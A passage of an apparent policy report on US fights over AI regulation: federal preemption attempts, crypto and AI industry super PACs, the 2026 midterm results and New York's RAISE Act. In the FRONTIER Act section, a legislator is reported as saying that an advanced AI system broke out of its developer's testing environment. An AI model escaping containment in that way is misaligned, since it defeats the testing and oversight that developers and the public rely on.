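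McCune and Perault also say that people misunderstood the text. Perault is right that general laws would have survived, and he says a16z would also have let states pass fraud statutes aimed specifically at AI. But the critics were right about the moratorium's effect on AI safety laws. McCune seems to have had mixed feelings. In September 2025 he wasn't sure the firm would "completely agree" with suspending all state law for ten years, though he denied that the text did this. In 2026 he called the attempt "the right thing to do".

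### The defence bill

Supporters tried again that autumn with the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill. Congress passes it every year, so legislators like to attach measures that might not pass alone. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said in November 2025 that Republican leaders were considering using it to preempt state AI laws. Trump then called for "one Federal Standard" for AI and suggested using the defence bill to get it. Republicans who had opposed the moratorium objected again, as did Democrats. Scalise gave up in early December, and Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws about a week later. The defence bill became law without the provision.

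McCune's explanation doesn't fit this second failure well. The industry was better organised by then, with a super PAC and the president's public support. The defence bill was also bipartisan, because it needs Democratic votes to pass the Senate. Admittedly, supporters had only a few months to build a coalition. But they still had no federal protections to offer that would have persuaded Democrats, or Republicans like Blackburn, to give up the state laws.

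### What crypto got from the same Congress

On 18 July 2025, less than three weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, a win for the crypto industry and the first major federal statute on crypto. It regulates stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold a fixed value. A company needs a regulator's approval to issue them in the United States. It must hold a dollar in cash, short-term Treasury debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens, and publish the make-up of its reserves each month. State regulators may supervise issuers with up to $10 billion of stablecoins outstanding if the state's rules are substantially similar to the federal ones.

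The act passed the Senate 68 to 30 and the House 308 to 122, with support from 18 Democratic senators and 102 Democratic representatives. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other critics thought its protections were too weak and objected that the Trump family had its own stablecoin business. But the act gave stablecoin holders a legal claim on reserves that issuers could previously manage largely as they chose.

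It is also a licensing law, and a16z supported it while objecting to licences for AI. The two positions are partly consistent, because an inspector can check whether a stablecoin issuer has the money to pay back the dollars it promised, and the safety of a frontier model is harder to check. But the firm's willingness to accept a licence for stablecoins suggests that its objection to licensing AI isn't a matter of principle. Official approval helped crypto companies do business with banks and large customers who had been afraid to deal with them, whereas AI developers already had those customers.

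The crypto industry's larger goal was a market-structure law to settle which tokens are securities and which agency oversees the rest. The House passed its version, the Clarity Act, 294 to 134 on 17 July 2025. The Senate Banking Committee circulated a draft that month, and a16z asked for major revisions. According to FinanceFeeds' *Andreessen Horowitz Pushes Back on Draft Crypto Bill, Warns of Loopholes*, the firm was most concerned about a category of tokens called "ancillary assets", and warned that the draft could weaken investor protections and let companies exploit gaps between the rules. a16z seems unlikely to raise the same objection to an AI bill.

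After more than a year of negotiation, the Senate hadn't passed a market-structure bill. In September 2026, a motion to take up the Clarity Act fell 11 votes short of the 60 it needed. Unless senators revive the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

Crypto's record is therefore mixed, with one law and one stalled bill, but better than the AI industry's. The main reason seems to be that the two industries asked for different things. Crypto companies wanted Congress to write rules and would accept new duties in exchange for legal certainty. A legislator who voted for the GENIUS Act could tell constituents that it protected their money. AI companies didn't need a statute to operate, and they offered no new duties in return for the moratorium. A legislator who voted for it could point only to the promise of faster innovation, while state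 officials stood to lose powers they were already using.

There are other possible reasons. Crypto donors had spent heavily in the 2024 elections, before AI had a super PAC. Most voters also knew little about stablecoins, whereas parents had heard about chatbots and children. There are too few votes to compare to show how much each reason mattered. But money can't be the whole explanation, because the same donors couldn't get the Clarity Act through the Senate.

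### What a16z would accept

By 2026 the White House and a16z had both moved towards a federal statute. The December order had directed officials to recommend legislation. According to a16z, the White House's framework centred on "four C's": children, communities, copyright and censorship. In it, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens, but not the states' ordinary police powers or zoning laws. McCune and Perault praised the framework, particularly because it contained few proposals on how developers should build models. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* rejects the idea that Congress has to choose between innovation and safety.

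In the podcast they also discuss what might win over Democrats, including more money for enforcement agencies, some version of the Kids Online Safety Act, and a permanent legal basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. Perault would let CAISI offer startups a range of benchmarks, or standard tests, so that customers could compare models. He opposes letting it require a passing score before release, because developers would then need the government's permission.

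Perault says a16z also uses "licensing" more broadly, to cover voluntary schemes in which a developer has an approved organisation verify its model in return for some protection from lawsuits, although he admits that it is "probably not exactly the right term". He worries that large companies would find the process easier and get the legal protection, leaving startups exposed. McCune adds that the ten biggest laboratories could write the tests and have a regulator approve them, as happens in parts of the financial industry.

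Capture is a real danger, and private verifiers may be especially prone to it because the companies they check would be paying them. But a scheme could limit the effect on startups by covering only the largest developers. If a16z still opposed verification, its objection would be that the rule might later expand to cover startups, rather than that it burdens them now. Such an expansion is possible, but the same objection could be made to any law.

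### The Obernolte-Trahan bills

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill that would override state AI laws. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that she was motivated by what Anthropic's Mythos could do to computer systems, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). They and two more members from each party released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026.

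For three years, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office that lists California's AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is fighting in court, among the laws that would have been preempted. The document describes the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

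In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Violations could have cost them up to $1 million a day. They would also have needed audits by private "independent verification organizations" licensed by CAISI, which SB 53, the law the federal draft would have replaced, does not require. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the new duties, but the federal government could have halted a state's lawsuit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

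The draft's split of authority, with Congress regulating the development of models and the states regulating harmful uses, appears to have come from a16z. However, the firm's slogan was that government should regulate the use of AI and not its development, while the draft moved regulation of development from the states to the federal government.

A wide range of people objected to the draft bill. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, the technology trade group that had fought SB 1047, said its "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the bill a "hard no". Brad Carson, who runs the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said it would make a minimum standard the maximum and stop states from dealing with new harms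 as they appeared. TechNet, a group of technology executives, was more supportive and called the draft "a constructive starting point".

Carson's argument is stronger than a general defence of states' rights because AI changes faster than Congress acts. A federal rule that looks adequate when it passes may be out of date long before Congress amends it. A three-year limit on preemption partly addresses this problem, because the states would get their powers back if Congress did nothing.

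On 23 July the sponsors introduced the part of the draft on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would set tougher duties for larger developers, and only the very largest would need independent verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that the bill defines frontier models by the same threshold as SB 1047 and SB 53, 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department could change that threshold. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as does Scott Peters of California, one of the sponsors. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, gave a different reason. She said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, and that companies shouldn't be able to keep such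 incidents to themselves.

The new version preempts fewer laws than the draft but does so permanently. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the act would override state laws as soon as it took effect, while the market for independent verifiers would take years to set up. In the meantime, developers might face less outside scrutiny than they do now. ARI also objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations, and that loose wording could preempt state laws on patient or consumer safety. Congress could fix these problems fairly easily, for instance by keeping each state law in force until the federal audits begin.

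ARI's other objection, which is harder to resolve, is that the developer would decide for itself whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweighed the risks. The government could halt a deployment, but only after the company had made its decision, which could be too late for a model that anyone can download.

The bill went to two House committees. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September.

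### The Senate draft

Cruz, who had led the fight for the moratorium, was meanwhile negotiating a stronger bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The bill would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design the models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

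These terms closely resemble those of SB 1047, which required reasonable care and banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Opponents of that bill had said the federal government should set such rules. Two years later, Republican leaders in the Senate were discussing much the same rules for the whole country, along with a federal power to block releases, which California's bill hadn't given to any agency.

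Under a licensing law, a developer must wait for an official's approval, so delay hurts the company, whereas delay helps it if the official has to act to stop a release. Crypto founders who remember the FDIC's "pause" letters should prefer a power to block, especially with a right to go to court. Perault would probably still call it licensing if developers had to pass a government test first, and the senators hadn't settled who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted companies to work with government experts to verify and test models. As of mid-September the senators had published no text, and Cruz had cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess.

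### Federal lobbying

Federal lobbying reports give only a rough idea of how much the industry spent on any of these bills. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, as it established itself in Washington. Coinbase reported more than $3 million in 2022 and about $2.9 million in 2023, when its dispute with the SEC reached the courts. OpenAI, though much better known to the public, still spent less in 2024 than Coinbase had in 2022.

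Companies must list the subjects they lobbied on, but they don't have to say how much they spent on each. This matters most for a16z, because McCune says the firm's policy work covers AI, crypto, defence procurement, health, financial technology and taxes. Its annual total therefore can't show how much it spent on preemption.

The reports also leave out much of what might influence a vote, including lobbying in state capitals, donations to super PACs, advertising, and grants to think tanks. An investor who has dinner with the president doesn't necessarily have to register as a lobbyist. The same gaps exist on the other side, since a foundation's grant to an AI safety group is not a lobbying expense either. McCune says that the AI industry's political money "is dwarfed" by what effective altruists and their allies have spent over ten years. This claim can't be checked against lobbying reports,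 because most of the spending he means would not appear in them.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will write the next bill after they take control in January. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after the vote that they might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. He expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act within the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. With 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republican votes to end debate.

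They would also need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would be much harder, since it would take the votes of 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Hashim thinks the defeat makes Trump more likely to sign a bill he would once have rejected, but this is a guess, because Trump is unpredictable. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the Cato Institute, instead expects Trump to veto a "heavy-handed" bill, and therefore sees an opening for light federal rules that address the main concerns. A year and a half earlier, Cato had backed suspending state laws without any such rules, so even this position is a concession to the new Congress.

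Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that her party can't wait for a new president in 2028. Her bill will lapse with the old Congress unless it passes by early January, and she would negotiate its successor from a much stronger position. Democrats can still offer preemption in exchange for Republican votes and the industry's cooperation. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive even if Congress passes a federal standard. The industry could have gotten a three-year pause on state laws on AI development in exchange for audits of its largest companies, and it may now have to accept stricter terms for less preemption.

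## The super PACs Fairshake and Leading the Future

Collin McCune cited a16z's donation to Leading the Future, a super PAC for the AI industry, as one example of how the firm's side got organised after the moratorium failed. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Federal law forbids companies to donate to a candidate's campaign but lets them give any amount to a super PAC. Leading the Future had a model in Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, which a16z had helped fund in the 2024 elections.

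### How Fairshake worked in 2024

Fairshake got most of its money from Coinbase, a16z and Ripple, a payments company closely tied to the token XRP. It worked with Defend American Jobs, an affiliate that supported Republicans, and Protect Progress, an affiliate that supported Democrats. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counts $132.9 million of crypto spending on 67 House and Senate seats that year. Molly White is a persistent critic of the industry, but she builds her tracker, Tech Influence Watch, from official filings, and other journalists rely on it.

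The network offered politicians a blunt bargain. A person familiar with its approach told The New Yorker that it would help candidates who were pro-crypto, but "if you are anti we will tear you apart". The remark also appears in Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. (Transformer covers AI policy, and its publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which backed SB 1047.)

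The advertisements said little about crypto. One called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully" and falsely suggested that the candidate had taken money from the drug and oil industries. A Coinbase employee told The New Yorker that the aim was to hit politicians "where they are most sensitive", which is their re-election. Few people chose a senator based on crypto regulation, but an attack on a candidate's honesty could reach voters who had no opinion about it, and other politicians would still know who had paid for the attack.

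Fairshake needed to target only a few politicians to warn the rest. In the California Senate primary of March 2024, it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman. Porter was an ally of Elizabeth Warren, the crypto industry's best-known critic in the Senate. She finished third, about 16 points behind the two candidates who advanced, so she might well have lost anyway, but her defeat still served as a warning. A political operative described the message to The New Yorker as a threat to end the career of anyone "even slightly critical of us".

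The largest target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had not moved quickly to pass the industry's bills. Crypto groups spent $40.1 million on his race, and he lost to the Republican Bernie Moreno. Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points on the same day, which could also explain Brown's defeat.

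Fairshake also rewarded allies in both parties. White reports that it spent about $10 million each to help the Democrats Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego win Senate seats. This gave Democrats a reason not to treat crypto as a Republican cause.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns for limits on election spending, wrote in August 2024 that crypto was not the first industry to reward politicians who help it and threaten those who don't. He thought Fairshake was new in how much it raised directly from companies and how openly it used the money "as a looming threat". He later predicted that other industries would copy it.

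### What Leading the Future copied

Leading the Future started a year later, in August 2025, with more than $100 million in announced funding. Its backers were a16z; Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI; the AI search company Perplexity; and the investors Ron Conway, who had fought SB 1047, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. According to Transformer, the Wall Street Journal reported that they had modelled it on Fairshake.

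Leading the Future has nearly the same structure as Fairshake. It passes money to two other super PACs, American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats, and they buy the advertisements. The network also has a non-profit, Build American AI, which promotes the industry to the public and doesn't have to name its donors.

Fairshake and Leading the Future also share some staff. Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, was Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist. He now runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, a co-founder of the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, and he was still speaking for Fairshake after he took the second job, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Jill Barclay, another veteran of Targeted Victory, is the legal president of Build American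 AI. She was previously treasurer of a group that paid for attacks on politicians sceptical of crypto.

Build American AI's outreach to candidates looks similar to the crypto campaign's. In that campaign, a Targeted Victory executive ran Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase that graded candidates on their support for the industry. Build American AI has sent candidates a questionnaire about AI policy, though it isn't clear that it planned to publish grades.

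Most of the other links between the crypto and AI fights rest on similar arguments, which could have come from a common source. But the same investment firm funded both Fairshake and Leading the Future, and the same man spoke for both, within about a year. Targeted Victory's involvement is weaker evidence of a link, because it works for whoever hires it. Meta reportedly hired Targeted Victory in 2022 to turn the public against TikTok.

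One difference between the super PACs is that Fairshake's money came mainly from companies, which is what had struck Claypool. Leading the Future also lists a company, a16z, among its donors, but individuals gave it large sums in their own names. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. OpenAI can therefore say that the super PAC isn't its own, and it refers questions about Leading the Future to the group.

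### Chris Lehane

The political strategist Chris Lehane connects the two networks less formally. According to Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, he set up Fairshake, and Coinbase's chief operating officer, Emilie Choi, credits him with having "helped us flip DC on its head". In November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive, Lehane advised Altman as a consultant. He joined OpenAI early in 2024 and took over its global policy work that August, around the time he joined Coinbase's board. In early 2026 he was OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and still on Coinbase's board.

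Lapowsky writes that Leading the Future's founders had input from Lehane. The Wall Street Journal described a smaller role, reporting that he took part in early conversations about the need for industry-friendly policies. The Information reported that he gives the group informal advice, but none of these reports shows that he directs it.

Lehane's arrival also coincided with a change in OpenAI's politics. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a licensing regime, a position he has since abandoned. By late 2025 OpenAI was sending subpoenas to advocacy groups that had criticised it. Former colleagues see Lehane's methods in this, but OpenAI says that its lawyers ran the legal requests, not Lehane, and that it decided to oppose SB 1047 before he took charge of policy. OpenAI might have hardened its position without him, since its products had become far more valuable and it faced real bills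 instead of hypothetical ones.

### The network's money and the Delaware companies

Leading the Future may have raised less than most sources report. Lapowsky reports $125 million for 2025, and the election watchdog Campaign Legal Center (2026) puts the total at over $125 million in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The complaint lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million from their firm, $25 million from the Brockmans and $100,000 from Perplexity, a total of $125.1 million. But federal rules attribute a partnership's donation to its partners as well as to the firm, so the firm's $50 million and its founders' $50 million could be the same money. In that case, the listed donations total about $75 million.

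The lower figure fits better with what the network is known to have spent and kept. Its two spending arms paid their main contractors roughly $39 million by late October, and it had just over $20 million left after the elections. Transfers to Build American AI and spending on state races could explain some of the gap, but probably not $65 million.

The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported in October 2026 that the network had routed more than $30 million through two contractors, both new Delaware companies. American Mission had paid $17.4 million to one, Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big had paid $21.3 million to the other, Lantern Production Consultants, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

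The Campaign Legal Center had complained about these payments in May, when they were much smaller. It pointed out that both companies were formed on 30 October 2025, listed mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and had no websites. Each was supposedly providing its super PAC with everything from television advertising to text messages. By then, 97% of Think Big's spending had gone to Lantern, and about 94% of American Mission's had gone to Summit Ridge.

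A super PAC must publicly disclose whom it pays. If it hires a contractor that hires others, it ordinarily has to name only the contractor. The Campaign Legal Center argues that this doesn't apply when the contractor is an extension of the committee, because otherwise any campaign could hide its real suppliers behind a shell company. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. By late October, the FEC had too few commissioners to act on complaints, so it couldn't decide the matter.

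The network's donors are named publicly, but the arrangement conceals who works for it. Outsiders can't check how many of Fairshake's pollsters and advertising firms moved on to the AI campaign, beyond the few people whose names appear elsewhere.

### Public First

Fairshake never faced an opponent with comparable money, but within months Leading the Future faced one in Public First, a network of super PACs that wants stronger rules for AI. Its founders created it to counter Leading the Future. It also has an arm for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Its best-known leader is Brad Carson, who also runs the safety group ARI.

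Much of the network's support comes from Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its non-profit, Public First Action, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and several of the company's researchers gave to the network's super PACs. Kate Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, says the network believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so the leading developers need binding rules now and both parties have to take responsibility for the issue.

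*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's money on elections. The non-profit can still use the money to argue for regulation, which may free other donors' money for elections. David Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for endorsing a state law. Anthropic's funding of a political campaign about its own rules gives that accusation more substance, although the company is asking for more rules on itself, while Brockman is paying for a campaign for fewer.

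The safety side had outspent the industry by the end of the elections, although in December 2025 Transformer had expected it to have less money. Transformer's tracker, which Gage cites, lists $27.9 million in spending by Leading the Future and its allies and $44.4 million by groups that want stronger regulation. The second figure includes Public First, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, and two groups that want to turn AI industry money into a political liability, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together.

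### The retreat before November

The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Sledge attributes $21.3 million of that to the Democratic primary that Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, lost. That spring Leading the Future claimed victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, and Moffatt told Fox News that these wins had allowed the super PAC to "expand our footprint". In July it was holding back $31 million for the general election, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

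The network left most of that money unspent. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and, according to its latest reports, held $34 million. Public First had spent nothing on general election races until a few days earlier. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Claypool told The Intercept that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". Guardrails Alliance commissioned a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, in which about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had helped. The sponsor wanted that answer, and voters might say the same about almost any industry's money. But voters also went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November.

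Fairshake had largely avoided this problem. Its advertisements could leave out crypto because most voters had no strong feelings about it and rarely asked who was paying for the advertisements. An AI super PAC can also leave AI out of its advertisements, but an opponent can still raise the subject. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her Republican opponent, Senator Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline".

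### The results of November 2026

Crypto groups suffered the more expensive defeat in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown ran for the Senate again in a special election for JD Vance's former seat. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that they spent over $40 million supporting his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, and another $24 million attacking Brown. Brown won, despite the most the industry had ever spent on a single race and more than a third of all crypto groups' spending on the 2026 elections.

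Fairshake's main success in a close general election was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against the independent Dan Osborn. The Republican senator Pete Ricketts, a member of the Banking Committee, kept his seat. In Kentucky, crypto groups spent nearly $8 million to help Andy Barr win the Republican primary, and he then won Mitch McConnell's old seat.

In competitive general elections, the AI industry spent the most supporting Graham, who lost by about four points. Leading the Future also supported Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both conceded. The table shows the races that best illustrate the two industries' results. The amounts come from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) and from Grigera Naón and Sataua.

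| Race | Spending by crypto or AI groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | About $64 million from crypto groups for Husted and against Brown | Brown (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | $13.5 million from Fairshake against Osborn | Ricketts (R) |
| Wisconsin, 1st District | $1.9 million from crypto groups for Bryan Steil and against Mitchell Berman | Berman (D) |
| South Carolina Senate | Up to $4.8 million from Leading the Future and its allies for Graham | Andrews (D) |
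| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 from Leading the Future for Flint | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Buckhout, in her primary | Don Davis (D) |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 from Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz; $857,000 from Public First for Scott Singer | Moskowitz (D) |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Manny Rutinel (D) |

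The crypto industry lost more from Bryan Steil's defeat than the money it spent supporting him, because he chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets. On the AI side, Scott Wiener may be the most important winner for legislation. He wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and he won Nancy Pelosi's former San Francisco seat in Congress with Public First's support.

Accounts of these results broadly agree but differ in what they count. The day after the vote, White found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called so far, with $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. This count combines groups with opposite aims, since one of the three wins, Rutinel's, was a success for the campaign for AI regulation. Several of the nine losses, including the Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Michigan, involved smaller crypto groups, not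 Fairshake.

Fortune's headline that crypto "came up nearly dry" is fair in terms of money, since spending in Ohio far exceeded spending elsewhere, but the industry's candidates won most of their races. Stan (2026), citing Fortune, reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* for The Next Web that most Republicans backed by AI groups on either side lost. Both outlets take their totals of $170 million for crypto and $79 million for AI from White's tracker, so they don't independently confirm her figures. Transformer's tracker gives a lower AI total of $72.3 million, perhaps because it includes different committees.

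Estimates for South Carolina vary in the same way. Gage reports that official records show $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network for Graham. White reports nearly $4.1 million, and Sataua reports $4.8 million, a total that includes money from Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centres.

Gage also writes that the network lost every competitive general election race it entered. That claim leaves out Moskowitz, who won by five points in a race Sataua lists as competitive. It also overstates the network's activity in November, since the network spent its money for Buckhout on her primary, which she won.

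### Fairshake's 92%

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told the newsletter Crypto In America that the network had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races, or roughly 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), published ten days after the vote, divided almost the same set of races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's candidates had won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

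She counts 84 wins in 92 races, or 91%, which is close to Fairshake's own figure. But Fairshake backed favourites in 80% of the races, so it would have scored 80% even if it had lost all 18 competitive ones. Choosing sides in those 18 by coin toss would have given it an expected nine wins and an overall rate of 90%. It won 56% of them, and these were the races where its judgement or money could have made a difference. The overall rate therefore depends almost entirely on how many safe seats the network chose.

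Even that figure combines primaries and general elections. Fairshake won only one of four competitive general election races, which leaves nine wins in 14 for the primaries. The record is worse when measured by money, because about half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed losing candidates. Ohio has a huge effect on this measure, as safe seats do on the win rate.

White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which she also noticed in 2024. Stand With Crypto endorsed 39 candidates that year whose chances forecasters had estimated, and 27 of them had at least a 90% chance of winning. The strategy can make sense without any intent to deceive, because a grateful incumbent in a safe seat is worth more to an industry than a challenger who loses. In 2026, 26 seats got almost identical sums of about $150,000 each. Such spending is not evidence that the industry decides elections.

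Groups on the other side also have misleading records. Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates in November and Guardrails Alliance opposed five. All of them lost, which Gage reports as 11 for 11. Both groups opposed Husted, so together they opposed ten different candidates. All but one were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

### What the networks made of it

Leading the Future said it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares". The group still has money, so this may be a sincere plan, or it may just be what a losing side says. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports, although OpenAI's president had been one of the network's largest donors.

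Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson said, "We showed our might", but the group's record is weak evidence of its influence. The Democrats whom Gage lists as its November candidates won, including Rutinel and Wiener, while most of its Republicans lost, though Ricketts won. A candidate's party predicted the result much better than the source of the money did.

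### Whether the spending works

Ohio comes close to a test of Fairshake's power to decide an election, but the results conflict. Crypto groups spent $40 million on the race in 2024, when Brown lost, and $64 million in 2026, when he won. The most obvious difference is that 2024 was a good year for Republicans and 2026 a very good one for Democrats, though Brown also faced different opponents. The money may have widened his defeat in 2024 or narrowed his victory in 2026, but no one can know how many votes he would have received without it.

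In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt got round some of these difficulties by comparing House races in which the same two candidates had met more than once, so that differences in their appeal would largely cancel out. An extra $100,000 of campaign spending, in 1990 dollars, changed the result by only about a third of a percentage point. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as visits and mail, and estimated that its average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. They found effects in primaries and ballot-measure votes, where voters can't simply choose by party.

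Neither study was about super PACs, and their findings may not apply to a $64 million campaign. But the difference between general elections and primaries fits crypto's record. Of the $48.5 million that crypto groups spent on competitive primaries and runoffs in 2026, $30.8 million backed winners. Candidates in primaries are often little known, and an outside group can pay for most of what voters hear about them. Even so, Juliana Stratton won the Illinois Democratic Senate primary by nearly eight points after the industry spent about $10 million against her.

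Fairshake may have influence even if it changes few votes, though. In late 2024 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". If legislators believe this, they may vote with the industry before it spends anything against them. Leading the Future named Bores as its first target more than a year before the election. He told Lapowsky that it announced this so early mainly "to try to scare anyone else from taking action".

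In a 2013 model by the economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan, an interest group can win a politician's support by threatening to fund the politician's opponent. If the threat works, the group spends nothing, so its spending understates its influence. The model also predicts that narrow interests will give mostly to candidates who are going to win easily, and Chamon and Kaplan found this pattern in House elections of the 1980s. Fairshake's support for 74 likely winners looks much like it. The model shows that fear could influence politicians without showing up in spending records, but not that it changed anyone's vote on crypto or AI.

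Those votes give mixed evidence. The GENIUS Act passed the year after Brown's first defeat with the support of many Democrats, as one would expect if they feared Fairshake, but they also had other reasons to support it. Fear of the industry wasn't enough to get the Clarity Act through the Senate in September 2026, when crypto groups had about $260 million for the elections and had not yet lost in Ohio.

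Leading the Future has had fewer visible successes than Fairshake. A month after it started, Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, and Congress dropped preemption from the defence bill that December. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia attacked AI super PACs and tech oligarchs in his campaign for the state Senate and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He had also refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to. However, these are cases in which the threat failed publicly, and they would not include a legislator who quietly decided not to introduce a bill.

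White thinks Brown's return has damaged crypto's hold on Congress, because so much of it depended on lawmakers' fear. But crypto groups spent about $170 million of their $260 million, and the roughly $90 million they still have is more than all the AI super PACs spent on the 2026 elections.

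## New York's RAISE Act and the campaign against its sponsor

The first politician Leading the Future tried to defeat was Alex Bores, a Democrat who represents part of Manhattan's East Side in the New York State Assembly. He has a computer science degree and worked at the data company Palantir before entering politics. In 2025 he and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which made New York the second state to enact a major AI safety law. Parts of the technology industry lobbied to weaken the bill, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million to keep Bores out of Congress. This episode resembles Fairshake's crypto campaigns more closely than any other in the fight over AI rules.

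### The bill the legislature passed

The sponsors had already made significant concessions before the legislature voted. The first Senate version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required yearly outside audits and protected employees who reported dangers. It would have allowed fines of up to 5% of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, or 15% for later violations. The bill that both houses passed on 12 June 2025 dropped the audits and employee protections and capped fines at fixed amounts.

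The bill that passed, archived in AGORA as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, much like SB 1047. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. Its duties applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

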